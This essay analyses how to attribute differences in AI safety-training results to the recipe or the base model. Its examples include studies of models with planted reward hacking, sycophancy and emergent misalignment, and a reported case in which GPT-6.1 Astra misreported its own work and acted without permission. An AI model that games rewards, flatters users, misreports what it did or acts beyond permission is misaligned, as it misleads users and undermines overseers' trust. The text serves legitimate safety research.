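Besides ACT and BCT, Africa and Mani tested five methods in which the model produces its own training answers. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three answers. Diverse decoding generates answers by three procedures and uses a small separate model to choose among them. Multi-view keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. Self-refinement has the model revise a draft, and self-rewarding has it score its own answer. The table gives the mean change in each fault in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. The means for these five methods exclude the 70B models,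 but the run counts include them.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Self-confidence | Diverse decoding | Multi-view | Self-refinement | Self-rewarding | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | −2.8 | −27.7 | −2.0 | −11.6 | −1.5 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −1.4 | −5.3 | −1.9 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 | +2.2 | −3.9 | +2.5 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
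| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | −1.7 | +4.2 | +7.8 | +6.0 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, usually increased sycophancy, and had no steady effect on spurious correlations. The method mattered a great deal. ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs, while self-rewarding hardly changed the average. The large effects of ACT and BCT may have an unwelcome cause, though. One of the paper's tables puts accuracy on MMLU at 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods, and guessing would score 25%. A model in that state might stop exploiting tests because it can no longer do much of anything. (The paper's averages by base model are hard to reconcile with these figures, so I would not lean on them heavily.)

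The effect also depended on the base model. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 61.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 44.7 in Mistral 7B and 36.7 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of the same Llama model. The average reduction across all five smaller models was 27.7 points, so reward hacking must have risen by about 2 points on average in the remaining two, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS-20B. Because the method, the fault and the test stay the same, these differences are much closer to effect modification than differences between methods or faults are.

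Averaging over the five methods that generate answers gives a broader comparison:

| Fault | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 | +8.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 | +23.0 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 | −25.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 | −22.2 |

Africa and Mani conclude that earlier tuning with human feedback protects a model against the rise in sycophancy. The 8B figures fit this conclusion, but a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. Before consistency training, the sycophantic models agreed with wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, so some of them probably had little room to get worse. If the Instruct models were among these, the comparison is weaker evidence that earlier tuning protects a model.

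The reversal for reward hacking at 70B is striking because it holds on any scale used to measure the effect, and reward hacking increased in all ten runs. But the 70B models also trained at a lower learning rate and for more passes over the data, with one seed each, so size was not the only difference. Africa and Mani call the 70B results exploratory.

The contrast between reward hacking and sycophancy is not clear evidence of effect modification, because the measured behaviour changed along with the model. Reward-hacking models were tested for reward hacking, and sycophantic models for sycophancy. The same training might have had both effects on a single model. Separating these possibilities would require measuring both behaviours in both kinds of model. Africa and Mani did give the models one common test, StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests. The average score rose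 from 0.003 to 0.113, and 489 of 494 runs got worse. But the starting score was so close to zero that scores had almost no room to fall, so the number of runs that got worse is less informative than the size of the rise.

The paper also proves a result about why one method might help some models and harm others. Suppose a method draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η rises with s, the selected answers show the fault at least as often as a random answer does, and drawing more answers never lowers the fault rate. If η falls with s, selection helps. Since η depends on the model that writes the answers, the same selection rule can make the fault more common with one base model and less common with another.

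In practice, η was nearly flat in most cases, varying by less than 10 points, and in one experiment on reward hacking a single candidate did about as well as the best of many. Training models on their own most probable answers, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Africa and Mani infer that training on self-generated text causes much of the improvement, while selection and revision contribute to the rise in sycophancy. The theorem is sound, but the mechanism it describes apparently contributed little to these results.

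### One published recipe at three sizes

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to ordinary practice because nobody planted a fault in the models first. The paper gives a complete recipe for turning Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models into assistants and applies it at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The recipe is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Safety was one goal among several, and about 12% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning concerned safety or requests that the model should decline. The table gives the average score on six safety tests, where higher is safer.

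| Model | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| After DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| Final Tülu 3 model | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 |

These scores start after supervised fine-tuning, so they allow a before-and-after comparison of the later stages but not of the whole recipe. DPO lowered safety by 5.9 points at 8B, 5.4 at 70B and 2.2 at 405B. If we treat the distance from 100 as a failure rate, DPO multiplied it by 1.86 at 8B, 1.96 at 70B and 1.18 at 405B. The harm was therefore largest at 8B on the difference scale and at 70B on the ratio scale, although the gap between these two models is small enough on both scales to be chance. The final stage lowered safety slightly at 8B and 70B and raised it by 1.2 points at 405B.

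With Meta's own assistants as the control instead, the full Tülu 3 recipe was 10.3 points safer at 8B and 11.8 points safer at 70B, but 0.1 points less safe at 405B. Most of this variation across sizes comes from the control, since Meta's scores vary by more than 11 points while the final Tülu 3 scores lie within 3 points of one another.

Lambert and colleagues used a different mixture of preference data for each model size, so the version of DPO was not strictly the same, and the results don't establish that size weakens the recipe's advantage. The recipe doesn't quite hold k fixed, even though one team published it under one name for three models of the same family.

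### Moving a method to a larger model

The agents in the automated-researchers study (also titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) wrote each method as a self-contained program, which makes it easier to apply to another model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether the methods transferred to larger models for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, they took the leading methods on the small model, picked the one that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They report that the improvement persisted for all ten failures. The larger models also did at least as well with this training as without it in Petri, an audit in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and scores the worst behaviour that results.

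This is good evidence that the direction of the effect often stays the same when model size increases moderately, but weaker evidence about whether the effect stays equally large. The agents' main measure, the share of headroom closed, is the improvement divided by the greatest possible improvement. For a failure rate, that equals one minus the ratio of the rate with treatment to the rate without it, so models m and n in the invented example would both score 50% even though their failure rates fall by very different numbers of percentage points. A method could close the same share of the headroom on a large model as on a small one and still prevent far fewer failures on the large one.

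The way the winning methods were selected also complicates the comparison. Each was the best of roughly 150 that Chen and colleagues had scored on the small model, and they acknowledge that taking the maximum of noisy scores biases the result upwards. Some of each winner's lead was probably luck, which would not carry over to a larger model. The improvement could therefore look smaller on the larger model even if the true effect were the same at both sizes.

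*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also reports new searches on two much larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The best acceptable methods scored 21.61 on GLM and 38.66 on Qwen on a combined measure of ten kinds of failure. Each search produced its own winning method, so the gap could reflect a better method for Qwen, a more responsive model, or both. The paper warns against comparing the two scores directly.

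## Why a changed recipe and a changed model cannot be told apart, and the wrong conclusions that follow

Most disputes about a safety method start from less evidence than three sizes of Tülu or 108 faulty models. One laboratory tries the method on its own model, and another tries it on a different one. Suppose two laboratories both report on "method X". The first applies recipe K to base model M, and harmful responses fall from 40% to 10%. The second applies recipe L to base model N, and harmful responses fall from 40% to 35%.

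We assume for now that they used the same test, the same control (the base model without the training) and enough seeds to average out chance. Then τ(K, M) = −30 points and τ(L, N) = −5 points, a gap of 25 points. The choice of scale can't explain the gap. Both models started at 40%, so K on M has the larger effect whether we measure it as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

### The two empty cells

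Two recipes and two base models make four possible pairs, and the laboratories tried two of them.

| Effect on harmful responses | Base model M | Base model N |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe K | −30 | ? |
| Recipe L | ? | −5 |

Testing whether K and L are versions that differ in effect requires comparing two cells in the same column, and testing whether the base model modifies the effect requires comparing two cells in the same row. Neither comparison is possible here because the two filled cells are in different rows and different columns.

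The data do rule something out. If K and L had the same effect on M, and L had the same effect on M as on N, then τ(K, M) would equal τ(L, N) and there would be no gap. So either the recipes differ on M or the models differ under L, or both. Beyond that, the empty cells can hold anything. Four ways of filling them are worth keeping in mind, each with a story that could make it true:

- *Only the recipe matters.* L on M gives −5 and K on N gives −30. Perhaps L relies on a judge that gives high marks to harmful answers if they open with a warning, which would spoil the training of any model.
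- *Only the model matters.* L on M gives −30 and K on N gives −5. Perhaps N saw so few refusals in pretraining that neither recipe is long enough to teach it to refuse.
- *Only L on N fails.* L on M and K on N both give −30. Perhaps L rewards refusals that the model produces by itself, which M does now and then and N almost never does, while K supplies refusals written by people.
- *Only K on M works.* L on M and K on N both give −5. Perhaps L is too short to change any model much, and K trains on answers in a style that suits M but not N.

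All four fillings reproduce the two published results exactly. So would any other pair of numbers, including one with +10 for K on N, which would mean that the better-looking recipe makes N more dangerous. The fillings need not be equally probable. A reader who knows that N had almost no refusals in its pretraining data has a reason to suspect that the model explains the difference, and one who has seen L's judge at work may suspect the recipe. But that knowledge comes from outside the two studies, and the published results of −30 and −5 don't help to decide between the two explanations.

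### Dividing the gap between recipe and model

Even when all four combinations of recipe and model have been tested, there may be no single correct way to divide the difference in results between the recipe and the model.

Start from K on M and change one thing at a time until you reach L on N. If the recipe changes first, the path runs through L on M. Adding and subtracting τ(L, M) gives

τ(L, N) − τ(K, M) = [τ(L, M) − τ(K, M)] + [τ(L, N) − τ(L, M)].

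The left bracket is the recipe's share, measured on M, and the right bracket is the model's share, measured under L. If the model changes first, the path runs through K on N instead:

τ(L, N) − τ(K, M) = [τ(K, N) − τ(K, M)] + [τ(L, N) − τ(K, N)].

Here the model's share comes first, measured under K, and the recipe's share comes second, measured on N. Both equations are true whatever values the cells contain, and both add up to 25 points, but they can divide those points differently between the model and the recipe.

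| Filling | Recipe's share if the recipe changes first | Recipe's share if the model changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recipe matters | 25 | 25 |
| Only the model matters | 0 | 0 |
| Only L on N fails | 0 | 25 |
| Only K on M works | 25 | 0 |

In the row where only L on N fails, replacing K with L on model M changes nothing, because L works there too. Replacing M with N then shrinks the effect from −30 to −5, so the whole loss appears to come from the model. If the model changes first, the effect shrinks only when the recipe changes, so the whole loss appears to come from the recipe. Neither calculation contains an error. The failure needs both changes, so it appears to come from whichever is made second. Where only K on M works, either change is enough to lose the benefit, so the loss appears to come from whichever is made first.

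The two orders agree only when τ(L, M) + τ(K, N) = −35, the sum of the two filled cells, which means that the effects of the recipe and the model add. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, is a fair way of dividing responsibility but a poor guide to action. It assigns 12.5 points each to the recipe and the model both when only L on N fails and when only K on M works, although changing either the recipe or the model alone repairs the damage in the first case and not in the second.

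### Aliasing, and why more studies may not help

Statisticians have run into the same difficulty in studies of people. Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues (2018), in *Causal inference with two versions of treatment*, compared the memory of 591 men who had played American football in high school in the 1950s with that of 1,290 men who had not. Some of the controls had played baseball or another non-collision sport and others had played no sport, so "not playing football" came in two versions. These versions were visible in the data, but it was unclear whether the difference between them mattered. The groups were similar enough for all 591 players to be matched with controls of either kind.

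An anonymous reviewer asked what would happen if the baseball players resembled one sort of footballer and the non-athletes another. Comparing footballers with each group would then involve different footballers as well as different controls, and if the estimated effects differed, nobody could say which was responsible. Hasegawa and colleagues agree that in this setting variation in the treatment's effect is "aliased" with versions of the treatment. Two laboratories that each apply their own recipe to their own model have this problem from the start.

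More studies will not separate the effect of the recipe from that of the model if each new laboratory pairs its own recipe with its own model. With n laboratories, the table of recipes against models has n² cells, of which only n are filled. Ten laboratories fill 10 of 100 cells, and an eleventh adds one filled cell and 20 empty ones. Repeating K on M many times makes the −30 estimate more precise but provides no results for the other cells.

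Nor does it help much to assume that recipe and model contribute separately. Suppose, generously, that every effect is a sum,

τ(k, m) = μ + αₖ + βₘ,

where μ is a common level, αₖ belongs to the recipe and βₘ to the model. A laboratory that pairs its own recipe with its own model reports μ + α + β for that pair. Now add 5 points to its α and subtract 5 from its β. Its reported effect stays exactly the same, and because no other laboratory uses that recipe or that model, so does everybody else's. One can do this for each laboratory separately, with any number in place of 5, so no quantity of such reports can fix the α's and β's. A regression that includes an indicator for every recipe and every model will fail for the same reason.

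A single study that breaks the pairing is more informative than many that keep it. If somebody applies L to M and gets −5, only two of the four ways to fill in the table remain possible (only the recipe matters, or only K on M works). If the result is −30, the other two remain possible. A crossed design, which tests each recipe on each model, fills in the whole table.

A competent laboratory tunes its recipe to its model, as Lambert and colleagues did for each size of Tülu 3. This is right for the product, but it makes the effects of the two harder to separate, because the recipe changes whenever the model does. The published pairs of recipe and model are also likely to be those that suit each other.

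### The outcome measure and the luck of the seed

So far the two laboratories have shared a test and averaged over seeds. Real ones often do neither, which brings in two more suspects.

If each laboratory uses its own test, the table needs a third dimension for the test, and the two results fill only two of its eight cells. In the invented example, the second laboratory may have chosen harder attack prompts. On the first laboratory's test, N might have gone from 30% to 4%, an effect of −26 points that nobody would have called a failure.

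Tests can disagree even about the direction of a change. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes work by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their team, who had new models rewrite the next reply in real, anonymised conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They compared the results with the models' behaviour after release, for four models of the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour had shifted significantly from one model to the next, this simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, and standard tests got it right 54% of the time. These figures concern differences between released models, so they don't measure how well tests capture the effect of safety training on one base model, but they give reason to doubt comparisons of M and N that rely on standard tests.

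Agreeing on one benchmark solves only part of the problem, because the same prompts may work differently on two models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If N recognises the test and M doesn't, the two laboratories are measuring different things even though they use the same prompts. They can't correct for this by assuming that a model behaves better when it notices a test. In a study that OpenAI mentions, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking them.

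Chance variation between seeds is easier to quantify. In the earlier invented example of five runs of one recipe, the harmful-response rates had a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. Suppose that K on M and L on N have the same true effect, and that single runs of each vary by that much. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 9.1 × √2 ≈ 13 points. If the variation is roughly normal, a gap of 25 points or more in either direction occurs about one time in twenty. With five runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls below 6 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for a 25-point gap.

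The one-in-twenty figure applies to pairs of studies picked at random, but people tend to notice the pairs that disagree. If ten laboratories each did one run and the true effects were identical, the best and worst results would differ by about 28 points on average. Someone who reads all ten papers and asks why the best succeeded where the worst failed is probably trying to explain a difference due to chance.

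Checking whether the difference in results comes from the tests or from random seeds takes less work than training the missing combinations of recipe and model. The laboratories can exchange their trained models and run each other's tests without further training, and each can repeat its own recipe with new seeds.

### What each filling means for a decision

Suppose the 25-point gap remains after those checks, and the developer of N needs to improve a model that still gives harmful answers 35% of the time. The developer can keep N and switch to recipe K, or keep recipe L and switch to base model M. The table gives the harmful-response rate that would remain after either change.

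| Filling | Switch to K, keep N | Move to M, keep L | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recipe matters | 10% | 35% | Fix the recipe |
| Only the model matters | 35% | 10% | Choose another base model |
| Only L on N fails | 10% | 10% | Test each pair, and avoid only this one |
| Only K on M works | 35% | 35% | Test each pair, and change both |

If only the recipe matters but the developer blames the model, the developer pays for a new base model and loses whatever N was good at, without reducing harmful answers. If only the model matters but the developer blames the recipe, the developer can spend months refining safety training that will hardly change the model's behavior. Either mistake leaves 250,000 avoidable harmful answers per million attack prompts.

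When only recipe L on model N fails, the developer can solve its own problem by changing either the recipe or the model, but it may then mislead others about the cause. If it switches to recipe K and the rate drops to 10%, it may announce that L is a bad recipe, and laboratories that use L on model M with complete success may abandon it. If it switches to M instead, it may announce that N is a bad model.

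The most misleading case is the one where only recipe K on model M works. A careful developer who starts with L on N and changes one thing at a time will try K on N, then L on M, and see no improvement from either. The developer will conclude that neither the recipe nor the model is to blame, even though changing both together would have cut the rate from 35% to 10%.

If these four fillings are the only candidates, the developer should train N with K, which neither laboratory has done. If the rate falls to 10%, the developer has what it wanted. If the rate stays at 35%, N responds badly to both recipes, and the developer can instead adopt M with K, which the first laboratory has already shown to work. Either way, it doesn't need to know what L would do to M. Someone who wants to explain the gap does need to know, and so does anyone who has already committed to M and hopes to use L because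 it is cheaper.

### Four mistaken inferences

People rarely announce that they have filled in the empty cells. They do it by drawing a conclusion that needs a particular filling.

**"The method fails on small models."** Let N be the smaller of the two. The argument then runs:

1. Method X cut harmful responses by 30 points on M and by 5 on N.
2. N is smaller than M.
3. M and N received the same treatment.
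4. M and N differ in no other way that matters.
5. Therefore X fails on small models.

The two studies support only the first two premises. Premise 3 is false as stated because one model received K and the other L, and it could be defended only by showing that K and L have the same effect. If only the recipe matters, or if only L on N fails, then K works on the small model. Premise 4 would remain doubtful even if premise 3 were true, because models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. The conclusion is also about small models in general, but only one was tested. Zhang's remark about Llama 3-8B roughly follows this argument. If the conclusion is wrong, people who build small models stop looking for a recipe that would suit those models.

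**"The method is unreliable."** This conclusion assumes that a method whose results range from −30 to −5, as X's did, is unreliable. A coin is unreliable in the sense that the same toss can come out either way, but in all four fillings each cell has a fixed expected effect. If only the recipe matters, for example, K gives −30 on both models and L gives −5 on both, so a developer who knows which recipe it is using can predict the result very well. Detecting chance variation requires one laboratory to run one recipe on one base model with several seeds; a gap between two different recipe-model pairs can't reveal it. A developer can address scatter between seeds by training several times and testing every run, but doing this with a weak recipe only produces more weak results.

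The complaint still has some merit. A developer that knows only the name X, and cannot find out whether it will get recipe K or L, cannot reliably predict the result from it, even if both recipes are dependable. A fuller description of the recipes would solve this problem without changing the training.

**"It worked on our last model, so it will on the next."** Here M is the last model and N the next.

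1. K cut harmful responses by 30 points on M.
2. We will apply K to N.
3. K has about the same effect on N as on M.
4. Therefore K will cut harmful responses by about 30 points on N.

Premise 3 concerns an empty cell. It holds if only the recipe matters or if only L on N fails, and it is false under the other two ways of filling the cell. The methods that Chen and colleagues moved to larger models give it some support on the direction of the effect, but not on its size. Premise 2 is often false, because developers seldom keep their training the same from one model to the next.

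This inference matters for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By that definition, a case covers one system in one context. To reuse the old evidence, the builder of the next system must add an argument that the change of system doesn't matter, which is premise 3.

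In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to the proposal, such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That complexity is a reason to doubt premise 3 when the next model is more capable than the last, but it doesn't determine how much of the old evidence still counts. The blogger thezvi's outline of the guidelines, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, includes analysis of prior runs alongside reviews of the training data and adjustments to the graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not internal or external deployment, according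 to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI answers more directly in *How we measure alignment*, writing that evidence which established confidence in one generation "may no longer be sufficient for the next". Its practice fits this view. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and was evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage, with a safety review before a model could advance.

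OpenAI's own releases show that safety can slip from one generation to the next, even at a company that is trying to preserve it. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking for permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi. OpenAI cancelled the release. It hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model, so in the table's terms it has chosen to fix the recipe and keep the model. It may have good internal reasons for that choice, but the published facts are compatible with a fault in either the recipe or the model. According to the system card extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next pair of models scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were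 less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. These cases don't show that any one recipe lost its effect, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what stayed the same.

**"The average effect is positive, so adopt it."** The mean of −30 and −5 is −17.5 points, a respectable improvement ("positive" here means beneficial). Adopting on that basis requires two unsafe assumptions: that a new user's result will resemble the mean, and that "it" refers to something one can adopt. No recipe in the example has an effect of −17.5 on any model tested, and a developer can't train with half of K and half of L.

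The mean of the two published results, −17.5, need not equal the mean of all four cells in the table. The two means match if only the recipe matters or only the model does. But the four cells average −23.75 if only L on N fails, and −11.25 if only K on M works. If laboratories tune their recipes to their models, the published pairs will tend to be the good ones, and their average will overstate the benefit for anyone who combines a recipe from one paper with a model from another. If the cell for K on N were +10, both published studies would still show a benefit, but a developer who used K on N because of their average would raise its model's harmful-response rate from 40% to 50%.

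Reporting an average effect with a warning is better than reporting the average alone. In the football study, Hasegawa and colleagues report two intervals for the effect of football on a ten-word memory test. The first, which assumes that the two versions of "no football" are equivalent, runs from −0.308 to +0.099 words. The second, which should contain both effects if the versions differ, runs from −0.357 to +0.219. Both include zero and exclude an effect as large as half a word, the average decline between ages 65 and 72, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the versions matter. The wider interval can be used whether the effects differ because of the controls or because of the players, so aliasing doesn't affect this use of it.

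Using the same approach, a reader of the two safety studies would conclude that X had helped in both, by an amount between 5 and 30 points or somewhat beyond. That would be enough for a decision about those two pairs, but not about K on N or L on M, because the wider interval applies only to the pairs that researchers compared. An average is the right basis for a decision that applies to many models at once, provided that the models and recipes will be paired in about the same combinations as in the studies. A cloud provider that lets its customers go on training as they do now might be in that position, but a single developer choosing a recipe is not.

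### "We only need to know about our own model"

A developer might reply that only academics need to know why the rate fell, or whether it would have fallen on someone else's model. The developer can test its own trained model against its control, and it will release the model if the result is good enough.

For the model being tested, this is right. If L on N leaves harmful responses at 35%, users will encounter that rate whichever filling is true. A developer that tests every model thoroughly before release and never assumes that a result carries over makes none of the four mistakes.

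But the developer can run the direct test only after training. It has to choose a base model and a recipe and commit the money before then, so it needs an estimate for a pair it hasn't tried. If the result is disappointing, the developer learns from the test that the rate is 35%, but not what to change. A laboratory that reads about L on N and has neither is worse off. It can't use the finding that someone else's model became 5 points safer unless it can tell whether the improvement came from the recipe, the model or the combination.

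Tests can also miss failures, so developers rely on their expectations more than the reply implies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Until such evaluations exist, a developer's confidence in the untested part of a model's behaviour rests on a guess about an empty cell, namely that training which worked before has worked again.

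## When two base models receive the same training

To fill in the cell for recipe K on model N, somebody has to give N the training that M had. The obvious way is to get the first laboratory's code and data and run them on N. With some kinds of training that is enough. With reinforcement learning, N can go through exactly the same program and still learn from very different material, because N writes much of that material itself. Whether N has then had "the same training" as M depends on what the phrase means, and people use it for at least three things:

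- *The same recipe.* Both models go through one written procedure.
- *The same signal.* Both models receive the same examples, responses and rewards.
- *The same strength.* Training takes both models equally far by some stated measure, such as the reward they earn at the end or their distance from where they started.

Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers gives both models the same signal. (BCT is an exception, because each model supplies its own clean-prompt answers.) The signal's strength can still differ. If M already refuses most harmful prompts, examples of refusals will hardly change it, while N may have to change a lot.

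### What one recipe delivers to two models

Much of the research on reasoning models uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / S,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and S its standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the algorithm sets all the advantages to zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

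Suppose a training recipe gives a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for complying, with eight responses in each group. Model M initially refuses 20% of the time, so the chance that a group contains at least one refusal is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Model N initially refuses 0.5% of the time, so its chance is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 4%. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, M gets a training signal from roughly 830 and N from roughly 40. The gap then widens because M soon refuses more often and N doesn't.

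Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates, with no reward for near matches.

| Model | Produced the quotation before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
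| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, failed to learn the quotation because it never produced the one response that earned a reward. When researchers first fine-tuned it until it produced the line 42.8% of the time, the same reinforcement learning took it to 100%. Partial credit also helped. Qwen3-1.7B ended near 50% instead of 10% when it was rewarded for getting closer to the target. On a single competition math problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 10.2% correct with an all-or-nothing reward and to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps.

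### Version or base model?

Write s(k, m) for the signal that recipe k delivers when it runs on model m, and e(s, m) for the effect of a signal s on m. Leaving chance aside,

τ(k, m) = e(s(k, m), m).

The base model appears twice on the right-hand side because it both produces the training signal and learns from it. Comparing two models under the same recipe therefore changes both the signal and the learner. If we instead fix the signal s and compare e(s, M) with e(s, N), only the learner changes.

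Suppose the refusal recipe cuts harmful responses by 30 points in M and by 5 in N. If "the same training" means the same recipe, this is effect modification, because k was identical. Now suppose someone trains N on the stored responses and rewards from M's run, and N also improves by 30 points. Anyone who takes "the same training" to mean the same signal will conclude that the two models originally received different versions of the treatment, and that nobody noticed because nobody compared the training logs. Both sides agree on the facts: N rarely refused, so it had little to learn from, and it learns well from M's refusals.

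Matching on strength can also reclassify the difference as one between versions. N might reach M's final reward if its run lasts four times as long, and then improve by 30 points. If strength defines the treatment, N's original run was a weaker dose, and the gap was a difference between versions. But if the recipe defines the treatment, the longer run is a new version, and the original gap is still effect modification.

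| Held equal | Free to differ | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Responses, rewards, distance moved | What will happen if we run this method on our model? |
| Signal | Distance and direction moved | Do these models learn differently from the same material? |
| Strength | Recipe and signal | Once training has gone equally far, is one model safer, or has it lost more ability? |

Equal strength is the hardest of these to pin down. The training objective that Clay and colleagues give for reinforcement learning contains two candidates for the measure:

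U = E[r/c − D_KL(π‖π₀)],

where r is the reward, c a constant that sets how much reward counts, and the last term a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. That term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y that the trained model π writes. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they part. Equal reward and equal distance can disagree badly. If M starts out earning 0.7 and N 0.1, then bringing both to 0.8 will usually move N much further. Equal distance doesn't guarantee equal training in any useful sense either, since one model may have spent its distance on refusing and the other on changing its tone.

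A deeper problem is that final reward and distance are partly results of the training. Two people who run until their pulse reaches 150 have worked equally hard in one sense, but the fitter one has run much further. Similarly, matching models on final reward may hide the difference a developer would care about, which is that N needed four times as much computation.

For a claim about a safety method, the sensible default is to hold the recipe equal, because developers can choose the recipe and τ(k, m) is an effect of a recipe. Holding the signal equal requires controlling what the models train on, which is more useful to a scientist explaining a gap than to a company trying to close it.

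### Rewards from a coin toss

The most directly relevant experiments concern mathematics rather than safety, so a positive number below means more correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right, including rewards assigned at random. Models in the Qwen2.5-Math family still improved markedly on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems. Other families mostly did not, and base Llama models got worse. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so a natural reading is that something already in the Qwen models made the difference.

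Two base models may respond differently to the same training because one has already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. On a newer test, its completion rate was zero, like Llama's. Their explanation is that Qwen had seen MATH-500 during pretraining, and that training with random rewards led it to recall the answers. When they trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved its performance, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

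If they are right, the base model modifies the measured effect through its relation to the test, so the difference between models should disappear with a different test. The evidence doesn't quite show this, because the switch to fresh arithmetic changed the training problems as well as the test problems. Random rewards might have failed there because long sums with awkward fractions are a different kind of task.

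Shao and colleagues had offered a different explanation, based on clipping. GRPO limits how far one update can usefully raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its previous value. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. If Qwen's existing tendencies are good and Llama's aren't, the same algorithm would help Qwen and harm Llama, which is a fairly pure case of effect modification.

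In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues tested this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. (This is not the Chen who moved safety methods to larger models.) Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. These results are strong evidence against clipping as the source of the gains. Random rewards also improved a Llama model that had been further trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs, but they produced no comparable gains in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

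Chen and colleagues conclude from this that contamination doesn't explain the effect. The small Qwen model's result does suggest that contamination isn't sufficient, since that model was potentially contaminated too. But the Llama model's gains don't show that random rewards work without contamination, because Chen and colleagues describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

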